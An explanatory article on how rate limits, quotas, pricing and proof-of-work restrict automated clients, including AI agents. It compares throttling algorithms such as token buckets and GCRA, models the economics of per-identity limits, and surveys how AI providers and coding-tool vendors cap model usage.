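# Rate limits, quotas, prices and proof-of-work as limits on automated action

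## What is a throttle, and what does it count?

A throttle is any mechanism that limits how fast or how much a client can act, without judging whether each action is good or bad. The client may be a person with a browser, a script that downloads files overnight, or an AI agent, meaning a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps. Unlike a spam filter, which blocks messages for their content, a throttle might allow the first hundred messages of the day and block the rest, whatever they contain.

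Throttles are most common where programs use a service through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that the service publishes for software to use. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) describes rate limiting as widespread for APIs. It is a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical rules.

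### Kinds of limit, and units

A rate limit caps actions per unit of time. A login page that accepts five password attempts a minute has one. A quota caps total use over a longer period, such as the monthly data allowance on a phone plan. Engineers often use "quota" more loosely, and Polli and colleagues apply it to an allowance over a window of any length. A concurrency limit caps how many things may be in progress at once, as when a streaming service lets a household watch on two screens at a time.

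A price charges for each action, as a postage stamp does for each letter. Proof-of-work demands computation instead of money. For example, a visitor's browser may have to solve a puzzle before a page opens, one that takes much more computation to solve than to check. Neither method sets a maximum, so anyone willing to spend the money or computation can continue.

Rate limits and concurrency limits restrict different clients, though they can look alike from outside. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, allows at most 100 requests in progress at once through its main programming interface (*Rate limits for the REST API*). That permits 200 requests a second if each takes half a second, but only ten a second if each takes ten seconds. The concurrency limit therefore restricts slow, heavy work most, while a plain rate limit counts heavy and trivial requests the same.

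That second weakness explains why operators often count something other than requests. GitHub also assigns points to requests, one for most that read data and five for most that change it. It allows 900 points a minute on a single endpoint (one address within the API), enough for 900 reads or 180 writes. A further limit allows 90 seconds of processor time per 60 seconds of real time. These measures still left a gap in GitHub's second interface, GraphQL, where a client can request a great many nested objects in one query. GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) capped the resources that a single query can consume, however rarely the client sends one. A query over the cap returns partial results and an error.

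### Purposes

Polli and colleagues give three reasons for limits: to avoid overload, to share computing resources equitably, and to enforce other policies such as monetisation.

GitHub had a case of the first on 28 April 2025. Between 04:00 and 11:00 UTC, about 0.5% of its customers got errors when fetching raw files, and about as many may have had slow pages. GitHub's *Incident with Git Operations, API Requests and Issues* (2025) attributes the problems to queues that built up when scraping (the bulk extraction of data by program) changed the pattern of traffic. The company adjusted its limits and added flow control. Ten days later, GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) announced new limits for people and programs that do not log in, again citing scraping.

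Fair sharing is a different aim from protection, though the same mechanism often serves both. Amazon Web Services' *Throttling a tiered, multi-tenant REST API at scale using API Gateway* describes the "noisy neighbor" problem, in which one customer's excessive traffic degrades service for others on the same system. A single cap on all traffic would keep the machines running, but it would also turn away customers who send little traffic along with the noisy one. To throttle selectively, the operator has to know which customer sent each request.

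An operator that can tell customers apart can sell higher limits. GitHub, for example, normally counts requests that an app makes on a user's behalf towards a limit of 5,000 an hour. The limit rises to 15,000 if the app belongs to an organisation on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan.

A throttle can also limit damage before a person notices a fault. GitHub generally allows at most 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour. Suppose a faulty script posts the same comment all over the site. If its owner notices within five minutes, it has posted at most 400 times; after eight hours overnight, the figure could be 4,000. The cap only slows the damage, so somebody still has to notice the fault and stop the script. It also works better against accidents than against deliberate abuse, because a spammer who reaches the cap may well open a second account, which a faulty script does not do.

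### What happens on refusal

HTTP, the protocol browsers and other programs use to request web pages, attaches a three-digit status code to every response. In *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, Nottingham and Fielding (2012) defined code 429, "Too Many Requests", for a client that has sent too many requests in a given time. The response should explain the condition and may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before trying again. In their example, an imaginary site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and sets the wait at 3,600 seconds.

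Servers vary in how they follow this standard. GitHub refuses with either 429 or 403, the general "forbidden" code. In the draft by Polli and colleagues, a server can return 503 when its own capacity has temporarily dropped, to show that the client has not exceeded its allowance. The draft also has an error for "abnormal usage", meaning a pattern of requests that suggests a mistake or malice, and here throttling begins to involve judging conduct. The draft's main proposal is a pair of headers that warn clients before any refusal by stating the allowance and how much of it remains, such as 50 requests for the next 30 seconds. These figures are hints, so the server may refuse a client that has stayed within them or serve one with no allowance left.

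A program can repeat a request after being refused, and the server must still receive and answer each one. Nottingham and Fielding point out that under attack these answers themselves consume resources, so an operator may do better to drop the connection without replying. Much therefore depends on how the client behaves. When a client exceeds one of GitHub's secondary limits (the ones on concurrency, points, processor time and new content) and no header gives a retry time, GitHub asks it to wait at least a minute, then to increase the wait exponentially if the refusals continue. A program that keeps sending requests regardless may lose access altogether. Clients that are all given the same retry time will return together, so Polli and colleagues suggest adding small random differences to the times.

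The server does not enforce the rules in a robots.txt file. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, devised the file in 1994 after crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, had overwhelmed his site. In it, a site owner lists which parts of the site each named crawler may visit. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which made the custom a proposed standard, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that these "are not a form of access authorization". The standard's rules do not limit speed, so a compliant crawler may fetch the permitted pages at any speed. The crawler's operator also chooses the name that determines which rules apply to it, and can change that name freely.

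The two systems can conflict when a site throttles a crawler's request for robots.txt. If the request returns a code between 400 and 499, the standard lets the crawler treat the file as unavailable and fetch anything on the site. That range includes 429, so a literal reading of the standard lets the crawler ignore the site's rules.

### The counted identity

Every limit of the form "so many per hour" is counted against something, called the counted identity. It may be an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), an account, an API key (a secret string that a program sends to identify its owner), a device or a person. Nottingham and Fielding left the choice to each operator, and Polli and colleagues list several options, including the user, the application, the resource and combinations of these. GitHub uses at least five counted identities for its main hourly limits.

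| Counted identity at GitHub | Requests per hour | With the Enterprise Cloud plan |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, when nobody has logged in | 60 | no separate figure |
| User | 5,000 | 15,000, through apps of the organisation |
| App that reads public data under its own name (OAuth app) | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| One installation of a GitHub App | 5,000, rising with users and repositories to at most 12,500 | 15,000 |
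| Repository (a project's store of code), for its automated workflows | 1,000 | 15,000 |

The choice of which identity to count against determines how much a client gains by using several. A GitHub user who authorises ten apps still has one allowance of 5,000 requests an hour, because GitHub adds together the requests the apps make on that user's behalf. Someone who never logs in is limited to 60 requests an hour per IP address, so with 84 addresses that person could make 5,040, slightly more than one account allows. Acquiring many identities to get round a per-identity limit is called a Sybil attack.

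### Ceiling and cost

A small model captures what such an operator can do and what it costs. Let *N* be the number of identities and *L* the limit on each of them over some period. The most that the operator can do in that period is

ceiling = *N* × *L*.

If *p* is the price of one identity, *a* the number of actions and *c* the cost of each action, then

total cost = (*N* × *p*) + (*a* × *c*), where *a* cannot exceed *N* × *L*.

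Suppose each action brings in *v*. A rational operator who already has an identity pays only *c* for the next action, so they continue while *v* > *c*, until they reach the limit. They must then decide whether to buy another identity for *p*. A new identity permits *L* more actions, each with a gain of *v* − *c*, so it is worth buying if *L* × (*v* − *c*) > *p*, or equivalently if *v* > *c* + *p*/*L*. For an operator who can buy identities, the limit therefore adds *p*/*L* to the cost of each action.

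An invented example shows the difference. A service allows each account 100 messages a day. A club secretary who needs to reach 150 members one evening sends 100 messages and leaves the other 50 until the next day. An advertiser wants to send 10,000 messages, each of which earns one cent on average and costs a tenth of a cent to produce. Accounts sell for ten cents and last a day before the service closes them. The advertiser buys 100 accounts for $10, spends another $10 on the messages, and takes in $100. The limit reduces the advertiser's profit from $90 to $80.

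At five dollars an account, the same campaign would cost $510 and lose money. The break-even price is 90 cents an account, since each account sends 100 messages at a gain of 0.9 cents each. But that price depends on how long accounts survive. If each one lasts ten days, it sends 1,000 messages instead of 100, the break-even price rises to nine dollars, and a five-dollar account is profitable. Detecting bought accounts quickly can therefore make a campaign unprofitable, just as raising the price of accounts can.

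The operator of the service could instead cut *L*. At ten messages a day, a ten-cent account that lasts one day adds one cent to the cost of each message, and the advertiser stops, but the club secretary now needs fifteen days. This is the basic difficulty with limits per identity. When identities are cheap, only a very low limit deters the buyer, and honest users, who have one identity each, are fully bound by it. When identities are free, as with the names that crawlers choose for themselves, the surcharge is zero at any limit. Prices and proof-of-work avoid the problem by raising *c*, which applies to every action however many identities the sender holds, although it applies to honest users too.

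The model assumes that every action is equally valuable, though the ten-thousandth message may earn less than the first. It also assumes that identities are independent, though a service that can link a hundred accounts to one buyer may close them all at once. The actual cost of accounts has to be measured, as does the cost of running an AI model, which is part of *c* for anyone who uses agents.

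### Why agents change the picture

A person who clicks once every five seconds makes 720 requests an hour and has to stop to sleep. A program can use all 5,000 of GitHub's hourly requests around the clock, or 120,000 a day. Ordinary scripts could always do this, but somebody had to write each one for a particular task and usually for a particular API. An agent can also use interfaces built for people, by reading pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons. Human slowness used to limit activity on those pages, so nobody needed to set an explicit limit. A cap on the API alone does not limit an agent that uses the browser, but GitHub's caps on new content do, because they count actions on the website together with those made through the API.

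Operators can also run as many copies of an agent as they can afford. Copying by itself raises *a*, the number of actions the operator can attempt, but not *N*, since a thousand copies behind one account share that account's allowance. AWS's guidance for companies that host agents for many customers recommends per-customer limits at every shared layer, covering API requests (including bursts, which are runs of requests faster than the long-run rate), simultaneous calls to the model, and the memory and tools that the agents use. All of a customer's agents then share one allowance, however many the customer starts. This requires the host to know which customer is running each agent. A public website that the agents visit has only an IP address and perhaps an account to identify them by.

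## How do the standard rate-limiting algorithms work, and what bursts do they allow?

A limit of 60 requests a minute can mean at most 60 in each clock minute, at most 60 in any 60-second period, or a long-run average of one a second. A client that sends one request every second meets all three limits, but a burst can meet one and exceed another, so a server needs an exact rule for which requests to let through. Under each of the usual rules, the server keeps a small record for each identity whose requests it counts, and checks that record when a request arrives to decide whether to serve or refuse it.

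All of these algorithms assume that a refused client can try again later. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) adopts a test from engineers at the payments company Stripe: rate limits suit cases where users can change the pace of their requests without changing the outcome. Live notifications and moves in an online game fail that test, so they need more capacity or special queues.

### Fixed window

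The server keeps one counter for each identity and resets it to zero at the start of every minute. Each request adds one. Once the counter reaches 60, the server refuses that identity's requests until the next minute. This takes almost no memory, since the server stores only the counter and the minute it belongs to.

The limit allows bursts at the boundary between two minutes. A client that sends 60 requests at 12:00:59 and another 60 at 12:01:00 stays within the limit for both minutes, but the server receives 120 requests in about a second. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes the system at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other websites, and warns that such bursts can be a problem for endpoints that use a lot of resources.

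Some implementations start the window at the client's first request instead of on the minute, as described in *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the manual for the software library limits. This barely reduces the largest possible burst. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, a client can send one request to open the window, 59 just before it closes and 60 just after, so 119 arrive almost at once. The manual recommends fixed windows where low memory use matters most and occasional bursts are acceptable.

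Long windows allow larger bursts. Under a limit of 1,000 an hour, a client can send 2,000 requests around the turn of the hour. Polli and colleagues recommend pairing a long window with a short one. In one of their examples, a server allows 50 requests a minute and 1,000 an hour, so the largest burst across a boundary is 100.

### Sliding-window log

A server can exactly enforce a limit of 60 requests in any 60 seconds by recording the time of every request it serves. When a new request arrives, the server deletes the times that are more than 60 seconds old and counts the rest. If there are fewer than 60, it serves the request and adds the new time to the list. A client can still send all 60 requests at once, but it then has to wait a full minute before the server accepts another.

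The list can grow to 60 entries per client here, and to 5,000 under a limit of 5,000 an hour. ClassDojo, which makes a classroom app, kept such lists of timestamps in Redis, a fast in-memory database. Its *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021) reports that they caused performance problems in Redis, which left requests queuing and timing out. ClassDojo switched to plain counters and accepted a less exact result.

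Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that let websites encrypt their traffic, met the same problem on a larger scale. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) explains that it logged each certificate in a database table and counted the matching rows whenever somebody asked for another. By 2019 it had added six more limits, and the counting had become a heavy load on the database. Most of the windows were also a week long, so an honest subscriber who repeated the same request a few times could use up the allowance in moments and then be locked out for days.

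Let's Encrypt gives certificates away and asks for no contact details, so opening an account there costs nothing. Its original limit therefore counted certificates by an unusual identity, the registered domain (such as example.co.uk), because registering another domain costs money.

### Sliding-window counter

This method approximates the log with two counters, one for the current minute and one for the minute before. The server assumes that the previous minute's requests arrived evenly, and counts only the share that would still fall within the last 60 seconds:

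estimate = *P* × (1 − *f*) + *C*,

where *P* is the previous minute's count, *C* the current one, and *f* the fraction of the current minute that has passed. If a client made 60 requests in the previous minute and the current minute is a quarter gone, those 60 count as 60 × 0.75 = 45. The client can make 15 more straight away.

Real requests don't arrive evenly, so the estimate can be too high or too low. If all 60 came in the first second of the previous minute, none falls within the last 60 seconds, but the server still counts 45 and refuses the sixteenth new request. If they all came in the last second, the true count is 60, but the server still accepts another 15. In the worst case, a client can get 60 + *t* requests accepted in *t* seconds, for any *t* up to a minute. This allows nearly 120 requests in 60 seconds, but not all at once, because the previous minute still counts in full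 at the boundary.

Desgats reports a 2017 analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, in which the method wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of requests, or about 12,000. The estimated rate differed from the true one by 6% on average. The method let three sources exceed their limits, each by less than 15%, and blocked no source that was within its limit. This is good evidence that the method works for ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence that it works against a client that knows the formula and times its requests to exploit it. Even that client gains only a burst, since the current counter never passes 60 in a minute.

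### Token bucket

In the token bucket algorithm, a bucket holds at most *b* tokens, each of which permits one request. The server adds tokens at a steady rate of *r* per second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

No timer has to add the tokens one by one. The server stores the number of tokens and the time when it last worked that number out. When a request arrives, it calculates

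tokens = min(*b*, tokens + *r* × seconds elapsed),

and subtracts one if it can. The Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network, has a version of this in its code with a refill rate, a maximum and a current amount. The first two are settings that many clients can share, so each client adds only a couple of numbers.

The largest burst follows from simple bookkeeping. Over *t* seconds a client can spend whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, plus whatever the server adds in that time, which is at most *r* × *t*. So

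requests in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *rt*.

*Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for managing network traffic, uses the same bound to define what a sender may send. It applies the bound to data instead of requests, over time periods of every length.

For a limit of 60 requests a minute, *r* is one a second, but the operator still has to choose *b*. If *b* is 60, a client that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and a total of 120 in the first minute, then 60 in each minute after that. If *b* is 10, it can send 10 at once and a total of 70 in the first minute. An operator who can never serve more than 60 requests in any minute needs *b* + 60*r* to be at most 60. A bucket of 10 that refills at 50 a minute meets this condition, but reduces the steady rate by a sixth.

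An operator can use two buckets and have each request spend a token from both. Suppose the operator keeps the bucket of 60 and adds a small one that holds five tokens and refills at five a second. A client can still send a burst of 60 requests, but the burst now takes at least 11 seconds.

Refusing excess traffic is one of several options for a server. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on networks, lists three ways to handle a packet of data that exceeds the limit: delay it until there are enough tokens (shaping), drop it (policing), or mark it, sometimes for lower priority.

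### Leaky bucket and GCRA

Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two different things. One is a meter, in which each request adds a unit of water to a bucket that leaks at a constant rate, and the server refuses any request that would make the bucket overflow. The water level equals the capacity *b* minus the number of tokens in the equivalent token bucket, so both algorithms make the same decisions and allow the same bursts. According to Desgats, the standard limiter in nginx, a common web server program, works this way. Cloudflare decided against it, partly because customers would have had to tune both a rate and a burst size.

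The other kind of leaky bucket is a queue. Requests wait in the bucket and the server takes out one a second, so 60 that arrive together leave evenly over the next minute. No burst reaches the machines behind the queue. But the server has to hold the waiting requests in memory, and the last one waits 59 seconds, by which time the client may have given up.

The meter can run on a single number. The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA), which engineers first designed for telecommunications networks, stores only a theoretical arrival time, or TAT: the moment when the next request would be due if the client kept a perfectly steady pace. It has two settings, the interval *T* between requests at the steady pace and a tolerance *τ* for early ones. When a request arrives, the server takes these steps:

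1. If the current time is earlier than TAT − *τ*, refuse the request and leave TAT alone.
2. Otherwise serve it, and set TAT to *T* after either the current time or the old TAT, whichever is later.

For 60 requests a minute with a burst of 60, *T* is one second and *τ* is 59 seconds. An idle client's first request puts the TAT one second ahead of the clock, the second puts it two seconds ahead, and the sixtieth 60 seconds ahead. The server refuses the sixty-first because 60 seconds exceeds the 59-second tolerance. One second later the gap is 59 seconds, so the server can serve one more request. Taking the later of the two times in step 2 stops an idle client from saving up more than one full burst.

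In 2022, Let's Encrypt patched one of its limits so that subscribers earned requests back gradually, which cut the wait from as much as a week to about 1.4 days. It later replaced row counting with GCRA, which refills every limit gradually. Frank reports that operations on the main database then fell by 80%. When Let's Encrypt added another limit, the number of stored timestamps rose from 12.6 million to over 30 million within a week, with no noticeable slowdown. Let's Encrypt had also moved the data from a conventional database to Redis when it adopted GCRA. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the algorithm, though ClassDojo had trouble with a log even on Redis.

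### Concurrency limit

A server enforces a concurrency limit by counting the requests in progress. It adds one when it starts a request, subtracts one when it finishes, and refuses new work while the count is at the maximum. If a process crashes before it subtracts its request, that slot stays occupied permanently, so a careful designer makes slots expire.

As with GitHub's cap of 100 requests in progress, the rate this permits depends on how long each one takes. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the two:

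average number in progress = average arrival rate × average time each one takes.

Five slots allow up to 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 requests a second, or 600 a minute, if each request takes half a second, but only 10 a minute if each takes 30 seconds. The maximum rate matches the running example of 60 a minute only if each request takes five seconds. The largest burst is five requests, after which a new one can start only when an old one ends.

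A concurrency limit also automatically admits fewer requests when a server slows down. If an overloaded database makes each request take ten times as long, a limit of five concurrent requests admits a tenth as many per minute. A rate limit of 60 requests a minute still admits 60, so unfinished requests pile up.

### How much the choice matters

The table compares the rules at 60 requests a minute. Any bucket holds up to 60, and the concurrency limit has five slots.

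| Rule | Stored for each client | Most at once | Most in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One counter and its minute | 120, across a boundary | 120 |
| Sliding-window log | Up to 60 timestamps | 60 | 60 |
| Sliding-window counter | Two counters and their minute | 60 | Just under 120 |
| Token bucket, or leaky bucket as a meter | Level and time of last update | 60 | 120 |
| GCRA | One timestamp | 60 | 120 |
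| Leaky bucket as a queue | The waiting requests | 1 | 60 |
| Concurrency limit | Number in progress | 5 | About 600 at half a second each, 10 at 30 seconds each |

Over a whole day, a program that never stops can make about 86,400 requests under any of these rate limits, give or take one burst. The choice of algorithm therefore matters a good deal for protecting a server from overload, but it hardly affects how much a program can do over a long period.

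The possible burst also grows with the number of accounts a person has. A new account normally starts with a full token bucket, so if each bucket holds 60 requests, someone with 100 accounts can send 6,000 requests at once without any account exceeding its limit. A service could reduce this burst by starting newcomers with an almost empty bucket, but many web pages load dozens of files at once and would then break for honest first-time visitors.

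### Weighting requests by cost

All of these methods can count units other than requests, so that heavier requests use more of the limit. In a token bucket, a heavy request can take ten tokens instead of one. In GCRA, it moves the TAT forward by ten intervals. If a search uses ten units and a page view uses one, a limit of 60 units a minute permits six searches, 60 views or some mixture. A request that needs more tokens than the bucket can hold will never get through.

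The server needs to know how much of a client's allowance a request will use before serving it, but often it doesn't. GitHub's points are known in advance because they depend on the type of request, but processor time and the length of an AI model's answer are known only afterwards. The server can reserve a generous estimate and return the unused part, which holds back clients whose requests turn out to use little. Or it can deduct the actual usage afterwards and let the allowance fall below zero. A client can then exceed its allowance once, by as much as one request can use, or by more if it sends several together before the first deduction.

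### Counting across many servers

The examples so far use one server with one record, but a large service spreads its traffic over many servers. If each of ten servers keeps its own count and applies the full limit of 60 requests a minute, a client that reaches all ten can make 600. Giving each server a tenth of the limit keeps the total at 60, but a client whose connection stays on one server can then make only six requests a minute.

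The servers can instead share one central record. Every request then requires a round trip to the central store, and simultaneous requests can corrupt the count. Suppose a client with a limit of 60 has made 59 requests and sends two more, which land on different servers. Both servers read 59 and allow the request. An atomic operation prevents this by letting the store add one and return the new total in a single uninterruptible step. Redis offers this, and Frank gives it as one reason for choosing Redis. The operator must also decide whether the servers should allow every request when the store fails, which removes the limit, or refuse every request, which takes the whole service down.

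Cloudflare avoided a worldwide count by counting requests within each data centre. It announces the same IP address from all its data centres, and the network normally routes each visitor to the nearest one, so requests from one client address usually arrive at the same data centre. Desgats explains that the servers there serve each request immediately and update a shared counter in the background. When the counter passes the limit, a flag makes every server in that data centre start blocking the client, and each server keeps the block in memory until it ends. He credits this design with stopping attacks of up to 400,000 requests a second on a single domain without degrading service for legitimate users.

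This design lets some requests through above the limit. If it takes one second to spread the information that a client has exceeded its limit, a client that sends 1,000 requests a second gets roughly 1,000 extra through before it is blocked. That is harmless for ordinary web pages but less so where each request does something irreversible, such as placing an order. Separate counts in each data centre suit limits per IP address, because an address mostly stays with one data centre. An account can log in from machines all over the world, so a limit per account on the same design would be multiplied by the number of data centres the client could reach.

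### Retries and backoff

Clients usually retry refused requests, and if many retry at once, they can do more damage than the original burst. A daily quota that resets for everyone at 18:00 can cause the simultaneous retries that Polli and colleagues warn of. Outages have the same effect when clients fail at the same moment and wait the same time before retrying.

Retries can also multiply across layers. If an app tries each failed call to a service up to four times, and the service tries each failed database request up to four times, one tap on a screen can produce 16 database requests when the database is least able to handle them.

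The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the client doubles its wait after each failure, from one second to two, four, eight, up to some maximum. GitHub asks clients to do this when they repeatedly hit its secondary limits. But doubling alone isn't enough. Suppose 600 clients call a server at the same instant, and the server can handle 60 requests a second. It serves 60, and the other 540 return together one second later. It serves 60 of those, and the remaining 480 return together two seconds after that. The last group gets through on its tenth attempt, 511 seconds after the start, although the server could have served everyone in ten seconds.

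A random delay, which engineers call jitter, spreads out the retries. If the 540 refused clients each picked a random moment in the next ten seconds, about 54 would arrive each second and the server could serve nearly all of them on the first retry. Because the number of retrying clients is unknown, each client picks a random wait from a range that doubles after each failure. Token buckets and GCRA also help a little, because each client's wait depends on its own request history and not on a shared clock.

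All this depends on the client's cooperation. A program that retries constantly will often take the capacity that others leave free by waiting. Let's Encrypt found that nearly half of all its orders came from clients that kept requesting certificates and failing, often because of an expired domain or a wrong setting. In late 2024 it began to count consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain and to pause the pairs that never succeeded. According to Frank, this freed considerable capacity.

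### Telling clients about the limit

A client can pace its requests only if it knows the limit, and services announce their limits in incompatible ways. Depending on the service, a header may give a time in seconds, in milliseconds, as a calendar date, or as a count of seconds since 1970, which a program could mistake for a waiting time of more than fifty years.

The RateLimit header draft by Polli and colleagues would express reset times as seconds from now. A policy can combine several limits, such as 100 units per 60 seconds and 1,000 a day, and a unit can be a request, a byte of content or a request in progress. Servers can add a partition key, which identifies the share of capacity a request draws on, such as one user's. The draft leaves the choice of algorithm to the server. The same numbers could therefore describe a fixed window or a token bucket, so a client can't tell from them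 how large a burst is safe.

A server that reports its limits carelessly can cause the overload they should prevent. In one of the draft's examples, a service allows 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, an average of ten a second, but then reports that 10,000 units remain for the next ten seconds. A client that divides the remaining units by the remaining time will use 1,000 a second. The draft also warns clients not to trust the reported values blindly, since a faulty server could send a wait time of a million seconds.

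The IETF draft on rate-limit headers is not yet a standard. Draft 11 appeared on 23 May 2026 and expires on 24 November. In *Review of draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers*, Pardue (2026) judged draft 10 "Not ready" in January, though he thought the technical design seemed sound and objected mainly to the number of smaller faults. Some of the design is also still changing. A working copy from April 2026 by Polli and colleagues lets a server report how much quota each request used, which would help clients under weighted limits, but draft 11 has no such field.

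Until there is a standard, the status code sent with a refusal can be misleading. By default, nginx returns 503 to a client that exceeds its rate limit, as http.dev's *429 Too Many Requests* notes, and an operator has to change a setting to send 429 instead. A client that interprets 503 as the draft does will then attribute the refusal to an overloaded server rather than to its own request rate.

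## How do AI companies and agent operators cap a model's use?

A request to a language model may produce one word or a hundred pages, and the company running the model can't tell which until the answer is finished. AI companies therefore count both requests and model tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Many also cap spending, and the people who run agents often add their own limits.

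### Limits at the provider

OpenAI's *Rate limits* sets caps per minute and per day on requests and model tokens, and a customer has to stay under all of them. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits on the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). On the lowest standard tier, a customer of Claude Opus 5.5 is limited each minute to 4,000 requests, 2 million model tokens of input and 400,000 of output. If each answer is 2,000 model tokens long, the customer reaches the output limit after 200 requests, well before the request limit.

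An agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step. Providers can cache (store) the repeated part, and Anthropic doesn't count cached input towards the limit. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million.

These limits don't depend on how many API keys a customer has. Anthropic counts use per organisation, and OpenAI counts it per organisation and project. Google counts it per project and also sets a monthly cap across the whole billing account. Ten agents on one account share one allowance, as they do under GitHub's per-user limits.

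A customer's allowance depends on their usage tier. OpenAI and Google move customers to higher tiers mainly based on how much they have already paid, while Anthropic bases this on usage history and account standing.

| Provider | Lowest paid or standard tier | Monthly cap | Highest standard tier | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 paid | $100 | $1,000 paid | $200,000 |
| Google | Billing account linked | $250 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 |
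| Anthropic | "Start" | $500 | "Scale" | $200,000 |

Tiers make opening new accounts a less effective way to get around a limit, because each new account starts with a small allowance. Anthropic may place newcomers below its lowest standard tier, partly to prevent fraud.

Google also limits how much some customers can spend in any ten minutes, to $10 on its first paid tier and $200 on the two tiers above it. A first-tier customer who spends at the full rate reaches the $250 monthly cap in just over four hours.

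These figures change quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI had raised its lowest paid tier's limit on GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 model tokens a minute. Anthropic's highest standard cap was $5,000 a month in October 2025 and is now 40 times that amount.

OpenAI can also reject requests from a customer who is within every limit if their traffic grows too suddenly. Above 1 million input tokens a minute, it advises customers to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 10 million takes an hour and a half, which matters to anyone who wants to start a thousand agents at once.

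For work that can wait, the providers run batch queues with separate limits. OpenAI caps how many model tokens of input can wait in the queue for each model. Anthropic caps the number of waiting requests, from 200,000 on its lowest standard tier to 500,000 on its highest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google allows 5 million waiting model tokens on its first paid tier and 1 billion on its third. A queue limit works like a concurrency limit, so how much work a customer can finish in a day depends on how fast the provider processes the queue.

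### Reserving the maximum output

A request normally includes a maximum length for the answer. Some providers set aside that much of the customer's allowance in advance, so a customer can reach the limit after using little of the allowance.

Amazon Bedrock is a service that rents out models from several companies. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS deducts a request's input tokens plus its maximum output tokens from the customer's quota when the request arrives. It adjusts the deduction as the model writes and returns any unused tokens at the end. For some models, each output token counts as five or more tokens in the final figure.

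In AWS's example, a request has 4,000 model tokens of input that count toward the quota and a maximum output of 32,000, but the answer is 1,000 tokens long. AWS first deducts 36,000 tokens from the quota, then reduces the deduction to 9,000 when the request ends, counting each output token as five (4,000 + 5 × 1,000). If the customer's quota were 360,000 tokens a minute, only ten such requests could start together, though they would use 90,000 in total.

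If the customer lowers the maximum output to 1,250, the initial deduction falls to 5,250 and 68 requests can start together. But their final use would be 612,000, which exceeds the quota, because the initial deduction leaves out the fivefold weight on output. A high maximum wastes capacity, while a low one can let a burst of requests exceed the quota and may cut off long answers.

Customers who set no maximum on output can tie up far more of their quota than they use. In an AWS example, a Claude Sonnet request with 1,000 model tokens of input and a default maximum of 64,000 ties up 65,000 tokens of quota for an answer of 100 tokens. OpenAI also counts the maximum, or an estimate based on the length of the request if that is larger. Anthropic counts output only as the model produces it, so a high maximum does not use up extra quota.

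### Flat prices and agents that run all day

A flat monthly price works if most subscribers use much less than they could. Coding agents undermined that assumption because they can keep working while the subscriber sleeps.

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced a weekly limit on the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, to start on 28 August. The existing limit reset every five hours, so an agent that never stopped could use 33 of these periods a week, compared with ten for a subscriber who worked through two a day, five days a week. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic blamed account sharing, the resale of access and people who ran Claude around the clock. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

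Anthropic estimated from usage at the time that the weekly limit would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. VentureBeat reported that many developers thought it unfair to restrict more people because of what a few had done.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, instead changed what it counts towards a user's limit. Its $20 Pro plan had included 500 requests a month, with each request to Anthropic's Sonnet models counting as two. On 16 June 2025 it switched to $20 of model use at API prices, the per-token rates that developers pay. Truell (2025), in *Clarifying our pricing*, explained that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. By his figures, the typical user could still make about 225 Sonnet requests, down from 250, so the change mainly affected people who gave agents long tasks.

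At renewals after 15 September, Cursor's team plans also stopped charging a fixed eight cents for each extra Sonnet request, a price that had applied to quick questions and large programming tasks alike. Truell (2025) argued in *Updates to Teams pricing* that a fixed price made simple requests too expensive and difficult ones too cheap.

GitHub kept request-based pricing longer for Copilot, its coding assistant. On 20 April 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers to Copilot's paid individual plans and tightened usage limits. GitHub said that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than a plan's monthly price. It attributed this to long sessions in which agents worked in parallel, which it had recently tried to limit with a weekly cap on model tokens.

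A week later the company announced metered billing from 1 June. The $10 plan still costs $10 but now includes $10 of credits, which users spend at each model's API prices. GitHub (2026) said it made the change because a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same.

Anthropic also moved towards charging by usage. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that business customers would pay separately for access and usage, instead of paying $40 or $200 a month for each user. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit from 15 June for use by scripts and other programs, so automated work would no longer draw on the same allowance as interactive use.

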